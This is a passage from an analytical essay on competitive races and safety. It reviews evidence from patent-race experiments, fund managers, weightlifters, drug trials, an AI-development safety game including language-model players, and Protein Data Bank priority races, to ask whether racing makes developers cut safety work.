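According to the theory behind the game, once one player is two points ahead, the follower should give up and the leader should continue with low effort until the finish. The table shows how often players made each choice.

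| Position at the start of the round | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

Leaders did slow down, but later than the theory predicts. With a two-point lead, most still chose high effort. With a lead of five points or more, they chose low effort about 72% of the time, while followers that far behind almost always gave up. Kassab and Xie found that play moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so some of the extra effort probably came from inexperience. Some of it was also a sensible response to how opponents actually played, because followers two points behind usually didn't give up, which made low effort risky for the leader.

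An older experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001), tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which progress depends partly on luck. The results gave the model only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not change investment as the model predicted. Kassab and Xie's finding that followers work least may therefore depend on progress being certain in their game. A player four points behind in a game without luck can work out that catching up is nearly hopeless, but luck may make it worth staying in.

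Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran a different kind of race, in which firms innovate step by step and the researchers vary how strongly they compete. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, stronger competition made firms that were level with each other invest more and firms that were behind invest less. This again suggests that rivals push each other hardest when they are close.

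### Why the results differ

Followers innovated more than the leader in Lerner's study but invested less in Kassab and Xie's. The size of the gap may explain part of the difference. Carroll and McKendrick's team compared disk-drive leaders with the firms right behind them, and laboratory players who were only slightly behind also kept trying. The low average investment by followers in the laboratory includes many rounds in which they had no realistic chance of winning.

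The laboratory studies also measure effort as money spent, whereas the disk-drive studies measure new products. A follower that can study the leader's product may advance faster than the leader while spending less. Doraszelski's model concerns effort, so data on new products can support it only indirectly.

The largest difference is probably that the leaders in Kassab and Xie's game had no old product whose sales they could lose, so the game could not produce the replacement effect, which explained at least half of the delay in Igami's study. Their race also ended for good when somebody won, whereas a disk-drive maker that lost one round could try again with the next generation, which gave followers a reason to persist.

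Other field studies mostly agree with Lerner. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004) as further evidence that lagging firms try to catch up. The winners of patent races did more follow-on research than the losers, but they had a patent on the invention they were building on.

On balance, leaders ease off when they have a profitable old product to protect or a lead that rivals are unlikely to close. A leader with a rival close behind has little room to slow down and mostly keeps working. A careful company in front is therefore least likely to slow down when the race is close, which is also when the pressure to cut corners should be strongest.

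### Slower is not the same as safer

A leader that innovates less does not necessarily spend more on safety. It may keep the money, move its engineers to another product or raise its dividend. The incumbents Igami studied postponed the new drives while they kept selling the old ones. In Kassab and Xie's game, players who eased off kept the money because they had nothing else to spend it on.

None of these studies of disk drives, processors and patent races measures how leaders use the extra time their lead gives them. They record storage density, launch dates, processor quality or research effort, and a firm's figures could be the same whether it increased its safety testing or cut it. To learn this, a researcher would have to track how much safety work a firm did as its lead grew and shrank.

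The kind of delay matters too. Holding back a finished product for two months of tests can reveal dangers. The replacement effect instead gives a company a reason to put off introducing the new product, which adds no tests and could even leave less time for them. An incumbent that waits until newcomers are about to take its market, then hurries, may do its final checks under more pressure than a firm that had worked steadily. A leader could also become more careful without slowing down, by using its profits to hire more testers.

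Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment comes closest to measuring how careful competitors are. Safe development moved a player forward one step a round, and unsafe development one and a half. An exploratory analysis found that players took more unsafe steps when they were behind, which lends some support to the hope that a lead makes developers more careful. But players could slow down only by choosing safe development, whereas a real company can slow down without becoming safer. The players also bore the danger themselves, so a leader who played safe was protecting its own winnings and may not have given up any speed to protect somebody else.

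## Whether laggards take bigger risks

A laggard that carries on as before will probably lose, so a failed bet hurts it less than it would hurt a leader. Variance-seeking, which means preferring a long shot to an option with a better average result, can therefore make sense for a laggard.

Suppose two companies each have time for one more project before buyers choose between them. The leader's product scores 100 points and the laggard's 90. A safe project adds 5 points for certain. A risky one has a 20% chance of adding 20 points and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds only 4 on average. If both companies choose the safe project, they finish with 105 and 95 points, and the laggard loses. If only the laggard chooses the risky one, it has a 20% chance of reaching 110 points and winning, even though that project adds less on average.

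A leader that expects the laggard to gamble also has a reason to pick the worse project. If the leader plays safe, it loses 20% of the time. If it gambles too, it loses only when the laggard's project succeeds and its own fails, which happens 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). Secrecy increases the leader's risk-taking, because a leader that could see the laggard's result first would need to gamble only if the laggard had succeeded, and it would still lose just 16% of the time.

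Laggards that are further behind do not always take bigger risks. A laggard on 80 points gains nothing from the risky project, because even a success takes it only to 100, while the leader reaches 105 by playing safe. Unless it can find a riskier project with a larger possible gain, it may as well give up.

Evidence that laggards choose long shots does not by itself show that they are careless about safety. In this example, a failed project wastes only investors' money, whereas an AI developer that releases a model without checking whether the model helps people make weapons puts others at risk. Skipping the check also differs from a long shot because it is certain to save time and may never lead to harm, so a company that avoids long shots could still do it. Being behind might still make a company more willing to skip the check, since a firm with few sales and little reputation has less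 to lose from a scandal.

### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual funds are the classic place to look for variance-seeking. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money flows disproportionately to the year's best performers, so finishing near the top is worth far more to a fund than finishing in the middle. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to buy riskier shares. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this in 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns by more than funds that were winning. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance, which fits with managers competing for investors' money.

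The finding may come from the way they measured volatility. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, which is very little data. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, compared monthly and daily returns for 1985 to 1995. The monthly returns again suggested that losing funds took on more risk, but the pattern disappeared in the daily returns. Busse traced the discrepancy to correlation between one day's return and the next, which biases monthly estimates of volatility.

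Theory does not settle whether laggards take bigger risks. In a model by Basak that limits short selling (betting that a share price will fall), fund managers who are winning at mid-year choose more volatile portfolios than those who are losing. Basak argues that researchers who saw this pattern in real funds were wrong to conclude that managers weren't competing for rank. If so, a tournament could lead either winners or losers to take extra risk, and fund data are weak evidence about laggards in particular. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports a natural experiment with professional teams, in which the data did not support the theoretical prediction that those behind would take more risks in the final stage.

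### Weightlifters choosing their weights

Researchers have to guess from a manager's returns how much risk the manager intended to take, because returns record only how the gamble turned out. Weightlifters reveal the risk they intend to take by naming the weight before each attempt. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. A heavier weight is a bigger gamble because it would add more to the score but the lift is more likely to fail.

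In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Rankings change a lot during a competition, so they could compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks on the same day. This controls for differences in talent, which matters because stronger lifters both rank higher and lift more.

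Athletes who were somewhat behind chose heavier weights. In sixth place they asked for at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking the extra weight shrank, and below 17th place the choices were no different from a leader's. This fits the example of the 80-point laggard, since an athlete in 20th place has little hope of a medal even after a successful gamble. The 1.8 kg figure depends on a statistical correction for the effect of earlier lifts on rank. Simpler estimates put the difference at 0.65 to 0.9 kg, but they also show the extra weight rising and then falling further down the ranking.

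Other details suggest that the athletes were gambling deliberately. The largest jumps in risk between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Athletes also asked for 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, so that they had a place to gain and little to lose. They asked for 1.2 kg less than usual when the gaps were reversed.

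The added risk was small, though. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional 1.8 kg reduced a sixth-placed athlete's chance by only about two percentage points. Rank had a larger effect on performance. At the same weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when they were sixth than when they were first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to leaders performing worse under pressure. Someone who counted only failed lifts might wrongly conclude that leaders took more risks. The same mistake is easy to make about companies, because a run of failures at the leading firm could come from large risks or from strained staff.

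In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), Genakos suggested that a drug company lagging in a patent race may likewise start to explore riskier projects. This is plausible for risks to the company's own success. It is harder to extend the comparison to safety, because a weightlifter who fails loses only an attempt and has no safety check to skip to gain a better place.

### Drug companies with one product

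Some drug companies keep testing unpromising drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein's *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded firms began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with early-stage ones, which had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development. After a small Phase I trial, each company had to decide whether to pay for a larger Phase II trial, and then whether to go on to Phase III, which could involve thousands of patients.

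| Type of company | Drugs moved to Phase II within two years | Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | Phase II drugs moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 45.3% | 12% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage | 61.4% | 6% | 13.6% |
| Early-stage with large cash reserves | 75.6% | 4% | 3.2% |

Early-stage companies took more drugs forward, and those drugs did worse. The richest of these companies account for most of the difference. One of their 31 Phase II drugs reached Phase III.

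A company that is behind and has a single product looks like the laggard in the example, but Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation does not involve a rival. Let p be the chance that the Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of a success, I the cost of the trial, and A what the drug would fetch if the company stopped. Shareholders want to go ahead only if

pX − I ≥ A

Managers of a one-drug company may lose their jobs, or years of specialised knowledge, if the drug is dropped. They gain an extra private benefit b from continuing, so they go ahead if

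pX − I + b ≥ A

In an invented example, a success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million and the abandoned drug would fetch $6 million. Shareholders would then want at least a 15% chance of success. If continuing is itself worth $10 million to the managers (the benefit b), they would accept a 10% chance. Managers at a large company mostly choose among many drugs and have no special reason to save any one of them. Guedj and Scharfstein add that b could also represent overconfidence.

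The role of cash fits this account. A rich company can pay for a trial itself, but a company without much money has to ask investors, who can refuse to back a weak drug. If managers were gambling because they had fallen behind, it would be odd for the richest companies to gamble so much more than the rest, unless the others couldn't afford to.

There are other possible explanations. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, whom Guedj and Scharfstein cite, found in 2003 that small firms were slightly more likely to enter Phase II but less likely to advance to Phase III, and they credited large firms' experience in running trials. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which covers more than 3,000 drug projects, warns that companies choose which compounds to test in people partly for commercial reasons, so some types of company may test more promising drugs than others. Small companies might have had worse drugs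 from the start, which would explain their poor results but not why they moved more of their drugs forward.

Whatever the cause, these companies were not cutting safety work. Phase II trials test safety as well as effectiveness, so a company that continued was paying for more tests, and it still needed a regulator's approval to sell the drug. Shareholders bore most of the burden. Patients who joined trials of weak drugs bore some of it too, but a truce with rivals would not have spared them, because managers would have had the same reason to continue.

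### An AI race played for money

Players in laboratory patent races can choose how hard to work but not how safely. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which players could also choose how safely to work. They note that earlier contest experiments often found that people take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize, though the results vary with the rules. They wanted to see what happens when taking risks also lets players move faster over repeated rounds.

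In each round of the race to "technological supremacy", two players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and also earned more in that round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units (£2), which went to whoever was further ahead at the end or was shared if they tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

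Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback, according to the formula

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Only a winner or players who tied could have a setback, and they then lost everything they had earned in the race. A player who lost kept the small sums from each round, however often they had chosen unsafe development.

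Under these rules, every player moves at least one step a round and each unsafe choice adds half a step, so the winner is always the player who has made more unsafe choices, even if only one more. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who chooses unsafe development once, against an opponent who never does, wins the whole prize but faces a 10% chance of a setback. This choice earns 90 units on average, compared with 50 for playing safe throughout and tying. Edging ahead can therefore increase a player's average winnings even at the highest risk, as long as the opponent doesn't respond.

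Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onward. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the comparison between the 60% and 90% groups. They revised the model and added the 10% group after the players did not behave as the original model had predicted. The table compares how often people played unsafe with the revised model's predictions at its main setting, as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

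| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

In the model, successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. Always playing unsafe does best at low risk, while starting safe and then copying the opponent does best at the highest risk. Real players hardly reacted to the difference between 60% and 90% risk, so the first preregistered prediction failed. The 10% risk group played unsafe more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the main regressions, which adjusted for nationality and other traits. That group also took part later than the others and contained a different mix of people (69% were South African, against 23% of the 60% group). Adding a lot of random behaviour to the model brings it closer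 to the data, but it then explains less about why people chose as they did.

The other failed prediction was about personal taste for risk. To measure this, participants chose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that the strongest was a link with the opponent's last move. After a player chose safe, the odds of switching to unsafe in the next round were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. In the type of regression they had preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs in overall risk-taking, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

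The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful is thinner, even though the paper takes its title from it. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is just significant (p = 0.048) if the regression includes the player's opening move, and not significant if it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do it again. A simpler regression that ignores these combinations also weakly suggests that players in front were less careful.

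Under the game's rules, a player can get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than the opponent. Bold players therefore end up ahead and cautious ones behind, even if nobody reacts to the score. This makes it hard to tell whether a player's position affects how much risk they take. For this reason, Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations, not as effects of one round on the next.

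Pham and colleagues found that winners had a higher average rate of unsafe play than losers, by 16 percentage points. The rules guarantee that winners will have the higher rate, because a player wins by making more unsafe choices, so the difference doesn't prove that recklessness wins races. The size of the gap does show that many losers also played unsafe quite often.

### Language models as players

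Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the companies in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, followed the opponent's last move more closely than anything else the researchers recorded. GPT-5-nano had a similar average to Claude Sonnet 5, but its choices were more closely linked to the gap between the players. People also differed from one another far more than most of the models varied from race to race.

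In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, which fits the theory about laggards. It chose unsafe development in 20% of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. But when the researchers told it to act like an executive with a strong appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the game's rules caused the reversal, because players that often choose unsafe development tend to end up in front. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano, which chose unsafe development 84% of the time in the lead and 87% in last place.

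Instructions mattered much more than position in the race. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then altered the model's choices when P stood for safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical. The other models may have understood more, but their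 results are still evidence about how particular models respond to particular prompts, and can't substitute for evidence about how a company's managers make decisions.

### From a player's own money to other people's safety

The danger in this game threatened only the player who created it, so the result isn't necessarily a minimum for the risks people would take with strangers' safety. Selfish players would gamble more freely when others bear the danger, but someone who happily risks £2 of their own may refuse to risk injuring somebody else. The experiment didn't test which response is more common. A company also has lawyers, regulators and employees who may object, and their influence could increase or reduce the risks it takes.

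The setback also didn't apply to players who lost the race. A laggard therefore risked nothing by playing unsafe unless it caught up, which gave it unusually little reason to be careful. A real AI model can hurt people even if its developer stays in third place. The developer might then face lawsuits, which losing players did not, although a company close to bankruptcy may not care much about damages it will never pay.

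Players also saw every choice their opponent made. AI developers see each other's launches but often can't see which tests a rival has skipped, so they have less to copy. They may instead cut their own tests because they assume everyone else has. The game can't show this, because players never had to guess what their opponent had done. It also can't show that careless development is faster in real companies, because the rules made it faster in the game.

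The experiment is more useful as a guide to what to look for. Based on its strongest pattern, researchers could check whether developers shorten their safety work after seeing a rival do so, whether they are ahead or behind. The experiment's problem with position would also affect any study of how trailing AI companies behave. If cutting tests saves time, some companies will be ahead because they were careless, so a simple comparison of leaders with laggards will make falling behind look less dangerous than it is. A better test would follow companies that fell behind for a reason unrelated to their own caution, such as a late delivery of chips, and record whether they then shortened their safety testing.

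## Whether racing lowers the quality of the work

Shortening safety testing does harm only if less time leads to worse work (premise 3). The best evidence on this comes from priority races in science, because one field has objective scores for the quality of scientists' work.

### When to stop improving a result

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models a scientist who weighs the benefit of more work against the risk that a rival will publish first. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how much sooner it can make sense to stop when there is a rival.

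Suppose that the quality of a project is the square root of the months spent on it, so four months of work produce a quality of 2 and nine months a quality of 3. The reward is proportional to quality but loses 5% of its value each month, because the scientist would rather have it sooner. In each month there is also a chance that a rival publishes first, and the scientist then gets nothing. The expected reward from working for m months is

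√m × e^(−(r + h)m)

where r is the discount rate (5%) and h is the monthly chance of pre-emption. This is highest when

m = 1 / (2(r + h))

With no rival, h is zero and the best duration is 10 months. If h is 5%, the best duration is 5 months, and quality falls 29%, from 3.16 to 2.24. Halving the duration cuts quality by less than half because the early months of a project improve quality the most.

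Without a rival, the scientist in this example would find after 10 months that one more month would raise quality by about 5%, which only just makes up for the delay. The rival doubles the loss from waiting, so even a careful scientist would stop earlier, when another month would still raise quality by about 10%.

Scientists who face a rival finish too early for everyone else. In their formal appendix, Hill and Stein show that the best duration for society is the same as for a scientist without a rival. Society also wants results soon, which the discount rate accounts for, but it doesn't matter to society who publishes them. This conclusion assumes that scientists can finish sooner only by doing less, an assumption that favours premise 3. In reality, they might work longer hours or put other projects aside.

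Hill and Stein's model also lets scientists choose which projects to start. More scientists try to enter projects with high potential, meaning those likely to bring a lot of recognition, so each scientist expects more competition and spends less time on the work. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important projects. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that this reverses the usual idea that people take more care when a project matters more.

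### Protein structures as a test

Hill and Stein tested this using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing their paper about it. Scientists usually work out a protein's shape by growing the protein into a crystal, firing X-rays at the crystal, and building a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Growing a better crystal and refining the model both take time, and the scientists decide when the model is good enough.

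The archive has three scores that are useful for judging a structure:

- Resolution is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show.
- R-free is a measure of how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unlikely angle, which usually means that the model is wrong.

The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined the scores into one index. It has an advantage over citations, which depend on how interesting the topic is as well as how good the work is.

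They did use citations to estimate each project's potential. They predicted how a structure's citations over three years would rank against those of other structures, using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in the actual rankings, so they are only a rough guide to what scientists expected.

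Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, using about 16,000 newly solved structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a priority race (roughly 10% against 6%). Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter. Hill and Stein are more cautious about the time saved, because their data begin when the scientist takes the crystal to be X-rayed and leave out the months spent growing it.

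A difference of this size can matter to people who use the structures. A rough model may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit it takes more detail. By one published rule of thumb, about 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories have too poor a resolution for drug design, and about 45% have too poor an R-free score. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure falls short of these thresholds. That may be partly because drug companies' interest in a protein leads scientists to produce better structures of it.

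### Haste or difficulty

Something other than competition could explain the low quality of important projects. For example, careless scientists may be drawn to prominent topics. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, so differences between scientists explain only part of it. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in this comparison. They also found the pattern among papers in the same journal, which is evidence against the idea that differences in journals' standards cause it.

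A more serious objection is that important proteins may be harder to solve. Large proteins tend to have worse scores, but adjusting for size reduced the effect of potential on quality by only about 10%. Important proteins may still be harder in ways that size doesn't reflect and the archive doesn't record.

Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve many kinds of protein so that later structures become easier to work out. These groups publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, and care less about being first. If structures of important proteins are worse simply because those proteins are harder to solve, quality should fall by as much in these groups as elsewhere. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how high-potential structures differed from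 low-potential ones.

| Type of laboratory | Time taken | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 2.5 months shorter | About 0.7 lower |
| Structural-genomics | About 2 months longer | About 0.3 lower |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the rows to competition, an effect of just over four months and 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate conservative because the genomics groups may care somewhat about being first, in which case competition also explains part of the genomics groups' 0.3. The two kinds of laboratory produced work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, where there is little competition, so the genomics groups do not seem to be better in general. But they had larger teams and mostly worked on less studied proteins. The comparison would be misleading if these differences mattered more for high-potential proteins than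 for low-potential ones.

The genomics groups, whose work was at least as good, also finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. Project length is a poor measure of care when organisations work in different ways. It is more informative to see whether the same kind of organisation spends less time when it fears a rival.

Hill and Stein's direct comparison of structures that had been in a race with those that had not fits the argument less well. The raced structures took about five months less but were almost identical in quality. Hill and Stein attribute the similar quality to poor measurement of who was racing. Scientists hurry because they fear a rival, and in this secretive field they often don't know whether there is one, so a scientist who rushed because of a rival that never appeared would count as not having raced.

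To get around this, they used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species, probably because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Researchers spent about two months less on them, and the quality of the work was 0.2 standard deviations lower. Human proteins were also slightly simpler, so difficulty doesn't explain the lower quality. The comparison assumes that competition is the only reason the quality of work on human proteins would differ, which nobody can fully verify. The case that competition lowers quality is still strong because several imperfect checks agree.

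### What scientists expect to do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. A randomly chosen half read that another team was very unlikely to be working on something similar (less than a 10% chance), and the other half read that this was very likely (more than 90%). The 309 who completed the survey expected to spend 17 months on the project if a rival was unlikely and 11 months if one was likely.

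They also said which of six checks they would carry out before submitting a paper, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the computer code. The threat of a rival lowered their score on this list by only 3.4%, although the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating experiments and for running additional ones. So scientists who planned to save a third of the time planned to skip few checks. Some of the saving could come from working harder or leaving the project idle less often, which would support the objection that haste need not harm the work. But scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check, and the score does not distinguish hurried checks from careful ones.

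Hill and Stein found similar results when they surveyed researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received more than 8,000 complete responses. Scientists in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a likely rival, and in nearly every field they expected to do fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the survey, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to respond.

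### Losing costs less than scientists think

In the worked example, a scientist who finished second got nothing. Hill and Stein's companion study, *Scooped!*, measured the actual penalty for finishing second. They found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see another's work. All the teams had finished the research by then, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of being second. Winners were slightly more likely to come from top universities, but adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the results.

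The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or about 44% of the pair's total. Among winning teams, 88% published their work, and losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. About three-quarters of the citation penalty came from publishing in a less prominent journal.

Scientists expect being scooped to hurt a paper much more than it does. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning paper. The average estimate of the chance of being scooped between submission and publication was 27%, but the actual figure was about 3%, or 8% for projects closer to the one described in the survey.

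To see how this affects the incentive to hurry in the worked example, suppose that a scientist who loses carries on and receives a fixed share of what the winner would have received for work of the same quality. The discount rate and the monthly chance of pre-emption are both still 5%.

| What the loser receives | Best duration | Quality compared with having no rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 months | 29% lower |
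| 41% of the winner's reward (what scientists expect) | 6.6 months | 19% lower |
| 79% of the winner's reward (what Hill and Stein measured) | 8.7 months | 7% lower |

On these numbers, a scientist who knew the real penalty would lose about a third as much quality as one who shared the typical belief. People act on the penalty they expect, so even a mild race can cause a lot of haste if competitors think second place is worthless. Scientists also overestimate their chance of being scooped, which adds to this effect.

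The scientists' fears have some basis. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other papers over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. Papers released within a month of the winner's had almost as many citations, while those eight months behind had about half as many, so a team has a reason to hurry even when it expects to lose. But when a well-known laboratory lost to a lesser-known one, it still received more than half of the pair's citations, so an established team has less to fear from coming second.

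Teams that learned they had lost while still working on the structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already deposited their work when they lost. They were also more likely to add further structures to the paper and to study what the protein does, and many used the winner's published structure to help build their own. They seem to have chosen to do more extensive work once they could no longer be first. However, the 1.4-year gap overstates the effect of losing, because slow teams are more likely to lose before they finish, and the archive releases a deposited structure within a year in any case.

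### Deciding on less evidence

Rushed scientists can also collect less data before they reach a conclusion. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested this with students at Arizona State University. Players saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. They could click on a tile to reveal its colour, but only once a second, so greater certainty took more time. For example, a player who had seen six yellow tiles and one blue could be about 88% sure that yellow was in the majority, if every arrangement of the remaining tiles was equally likely.

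Some students played alone for 20 minutes, winning a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. Others played against the recorded results of an earlier student on the same grids, and they scored nothing on a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly. The students with a rival looked at fewer tiles and made more mistakes, even though those playing alone also had a reason to hurry, since faster guesses let them fit more grids into their 20 minutes. This comparison tests a rival's effect more directly than Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race, in which everybody had an opponent.

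Competition might also make people work harder, which could let them finish sooner without cutting corners. In another version of the game, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could gather evidence faster by calculating faster. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made students calculate faster, but they describe this result as inconclusive. The stakes were also small, at 15 cents a point. A company that expects to earn billions has far more reason to hire extra staff, and the game had no equivalent of hiring.

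Science could drift towards smaller samples even if no individual scientist decides to rush. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists in which successful research habits spread. As they explain in an earlier summary of the work, larger samples make it easier to detect a real effect but take longer to collect, which raises the risk of being scooped. Over time, the simulated population moved towards smaller samples and less reliable results. The simulation can't be used to measure how strong the effect is in real laboratories, because its outcome follows from the rules its designers chose.

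It is more useful for comparing remedies. The drift was weaker when scientists also received a good reward for coming second, as in the table above. Some journals now offer this by agreeing to consider papers whose findings a rival has already published. The drift was also weaker when each new study took more resources to set up, probably because a large fixed investment in each study makes running many small ones less worthwhile.

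Structural biologists once limited racing in a different way. When scientists announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them to work out its structure. Hill and Stein point out that this custom preserved competition where it was useful. Growing a crystal depends heavily on luck, so having several teams try makes success more likely. Once a team has good crystals, building the model mainly takes patience, and a second team adds little except pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

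### When someone can repair the work

Later work recovered most of the quality lost in these races. Hill and Stein found that the gap they attribute to racing was about 75% smaller when they compared the best version of each protein that anyone had deposited. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

Fixing rushed work took a lot of time because scientists could rarely build on it. Suppose a team could reach a certain level of detail in a year but stops after six months. Another team that wants that level of detail usually has to grow new crystals and start again, which takes the full year. Together, the teams spend 18 months on a result that the first could have produced in 12.

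Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because they counted between about 19,000 and 55,000 repeated structures, depending on the definition, and assumed each cost between $80,000 and $160,000. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The upper figures probably overstate the cost of racing because they include every repeated structure, and scientists also repeat structures for other reasons, such as having better equipment. But the estimate leaves out the cost of any delay to new drugs while researchers waited for a usable structure.

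Rushed work can be much easier to fix in other kinds of research. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of half as many species, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work. Publishing early would have done little harm, and other scientists would have had the first half sooner.

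Repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault and having a reason to fix it. The archive's scores make a poor structure easy to identify, and a scientist who needs a better one for drug design has a reason to produce it. A fault that no routine measurement reveals could remain for decades, and even a visible fault may last if the people able to correct it would get little credit.

Sometimes nobody can repair the work, however much they spend. Archaeologists destroy the layers of soil they dig through, so no later team can repeat a hurried excavation, whereas the protein can be crystallised again. A late repair also can't undo harm. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug after a rushed review, it can withdraw the drug later, but some of the patients who took it may already have died. The same would be true of an AI system that caused irreversible damage before its developer found the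 fault.

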